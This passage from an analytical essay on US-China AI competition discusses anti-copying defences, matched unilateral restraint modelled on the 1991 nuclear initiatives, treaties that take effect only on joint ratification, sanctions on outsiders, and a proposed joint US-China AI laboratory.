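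American companies can also protect their lead by making their models harder to copy. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic's early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that copiers harvest by 90–99%, though the company expects copiers to find ways around them. If such defences held, the lead would grow towards 13 months, and Washington could relax the chip controls somewhat. Beijing might resent the defences too, since China's commerce ministry says such copying is common practice in the industry, but they would only stop China from taking what it never had a right to.

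### Matching steps without a treaty

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for it to agree. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. These presidential nuclear initiatives covered thousands of warheads, and the two leaders settled on them far faster than negotiators could have drafted a treaty.

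Matched steps suit a government that is willing to act but doesn't want to spend years in talks or can't get a treaty through its legislature. They also suit the country in the lead if it doubts its rival's intentions, because it can start with a small step. With a six-month lead, it could pause development for two months, invite the follower to do the same, and still be four months ahead if the follower refused.

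But in 1991 both presidents had reasons of their own to want these weapons gone. A failed coup in Moscow that August had raised fears about who controlled the Soviet weapons. The initiatives also did not provide for inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of not finishing the job.

A country that is behind in AI might be able to match its rival's concession without giving anything up. If the United States paused all training runs above a size that only its own companies could afford, China could announce the same pause and carry on as before. The United States would need to ask for something different in return, such as a visit to a Chinese data centre.

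### Commitments that start together

A government that fears being bound alone can sign a treaty that takes effect only after named rivals ratify it. Gilligan's model assumes that one refusal leaves everyone without a treaty, and this clause would make that assumption true. Congress could approve a limit on American companies, knowing that the limit would either bind Chinese companies too or not apply at all.

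The number of specific states that must ratify a treaty can strongly affect when it takes effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by three named states (the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union) and any 40 others. It took effect in 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature. France and China already had nuclear weapons, but their ratification wasn't required, and they joined in 1992. The full nuclear test ban of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states. It is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have never ratified it.

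An AI treaty could require ratification by just the United States and China before taking effect. Either could then block it by doing nothing, and a government could sign to get credit for restraint it did not intend to practise, expecting the other never to ratify. A deadline would make this harder. If signatures lapsed after a year, for example, each government would have to decide whether to ratify while the other was watching. The ratification requirement would also do nothing to prevent cheating once the treaty was in force.

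### Rewards for members, penalties for outsiders

A treaty between the two leaders, the United States and China, would still need other countries to join, especially those with many chips. MIRI proposes that members share access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their expenses. The United States and China would join early and do much of the monitoring while it was most expensive.

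These rewards are meant for smaller states, which would otherwise have to help pay for intelligence work in which they have little experience. The rewards might also appeal to China, if it got computing power it can't buy now. They would lose their appeal if the countries hosting the clusters used access as leverage in other disputes. They would also do little for a government that mainly wants AI for its armed forces, since it would be unlikely to run military systems on computers that foreigners supervise.

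Members would penalize outsiders by refusing to sell them chips and banning imports of their AI services. MIRI explains that even an outsider with no hope of building superintelligence could cause trouble, because its companies could undercut those that have to follow the rules, researchers could move there, and a member could secretly send banned work there.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a related scheme for civilian AI in 2023. An international body would certify countries whose regulation met its standards, and certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified ones. The import ban is meant to persuade governments to meet the standards even if they would rather attract AI companies with lax rules. It would be hard to enforce for many products, because a customs officer can't tell by looking at a car whether the manufacturer designed it with AI from an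 uncertified country.

Denying chips should be easier, since very few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory those chips need. MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined an agreement, outsiders would find it virtually impossible to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

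Penalties are much less useful for bringing the United States or China into an agreement. Most countries trade too much with both to cut either off, and China has already gone years without the best American chips while staying seven or eight months behind. MIRI also mentions North Korea, which suffered crippling sanctions after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, but this precedent is discouraging because North Korea still has the weapons. MIRI thinks one reckless project outside the agreement could cancel out everyone else's restraint, and it relies on sabotage and seizure if sanctions fail.

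### Sharing the benefits

Rivals would have less reason to race to build advanced AI if they were going to share the benefits. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a joint laboratory with one American and one Chinese chief executive. The two governments would have equal control and take equal shares of the profits as tax revenue. As long as the laboratory stayed at the frontier, both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time, so neither could use them against the other first.

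In one analogy, the AI race is a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run if the rival has the full ten miles to go, but two runners who start side by side should agree to cancel the race.

Whether a country would rather race or cancel depends on its odds of winning. Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 50 to a country, losing is worth −100, and cancelling is worth 0. At even odds, each country expects to lose 25 by racing, so both would rather cancel. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, it expects to gain 20 by racing, while the follower expects to lose 70. The leader prefers to race whenever its chance of winning is above two-thirds.

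The joint laboratory therefore addresses the follower's fear of domination, but it addresses the leader's fear only if the race is close. Goldstein and Salib wrote two months after DeepSeek's R1 made the race look close to many Americans, though they themselves weren't sure it was. An American government that considers a lead of seven or eight months decisive would see the laboratory as giving away half of what it expects to win. Goldstein and Salib also accept that if AI speeds up its own progress, the leader may have more to gain from racing the further ahead it gets.

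Either country could also run a better laboratory in secret. Goldstein and Salib reply that the most powerful systems will probably need facilities too large to hide. They add that the two governments wouldn't need to know about every project, only that none was ahead of the joint one. They cite New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, as a precedent, though they acknowledge that its verification broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

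A joint laboratory wouldn't necessarily slow AI development, because two governments could run it as equals and still build a system that neither could control. It might work better as a reward for accepting a limit, with the governments capping what the laboratory may build and splitting its income. China would then get to use frontier models without the United States having to sell it the chips to train its own. The United States would give up its lead, as it would under any shared limit, and would probably want inspections in China in return.
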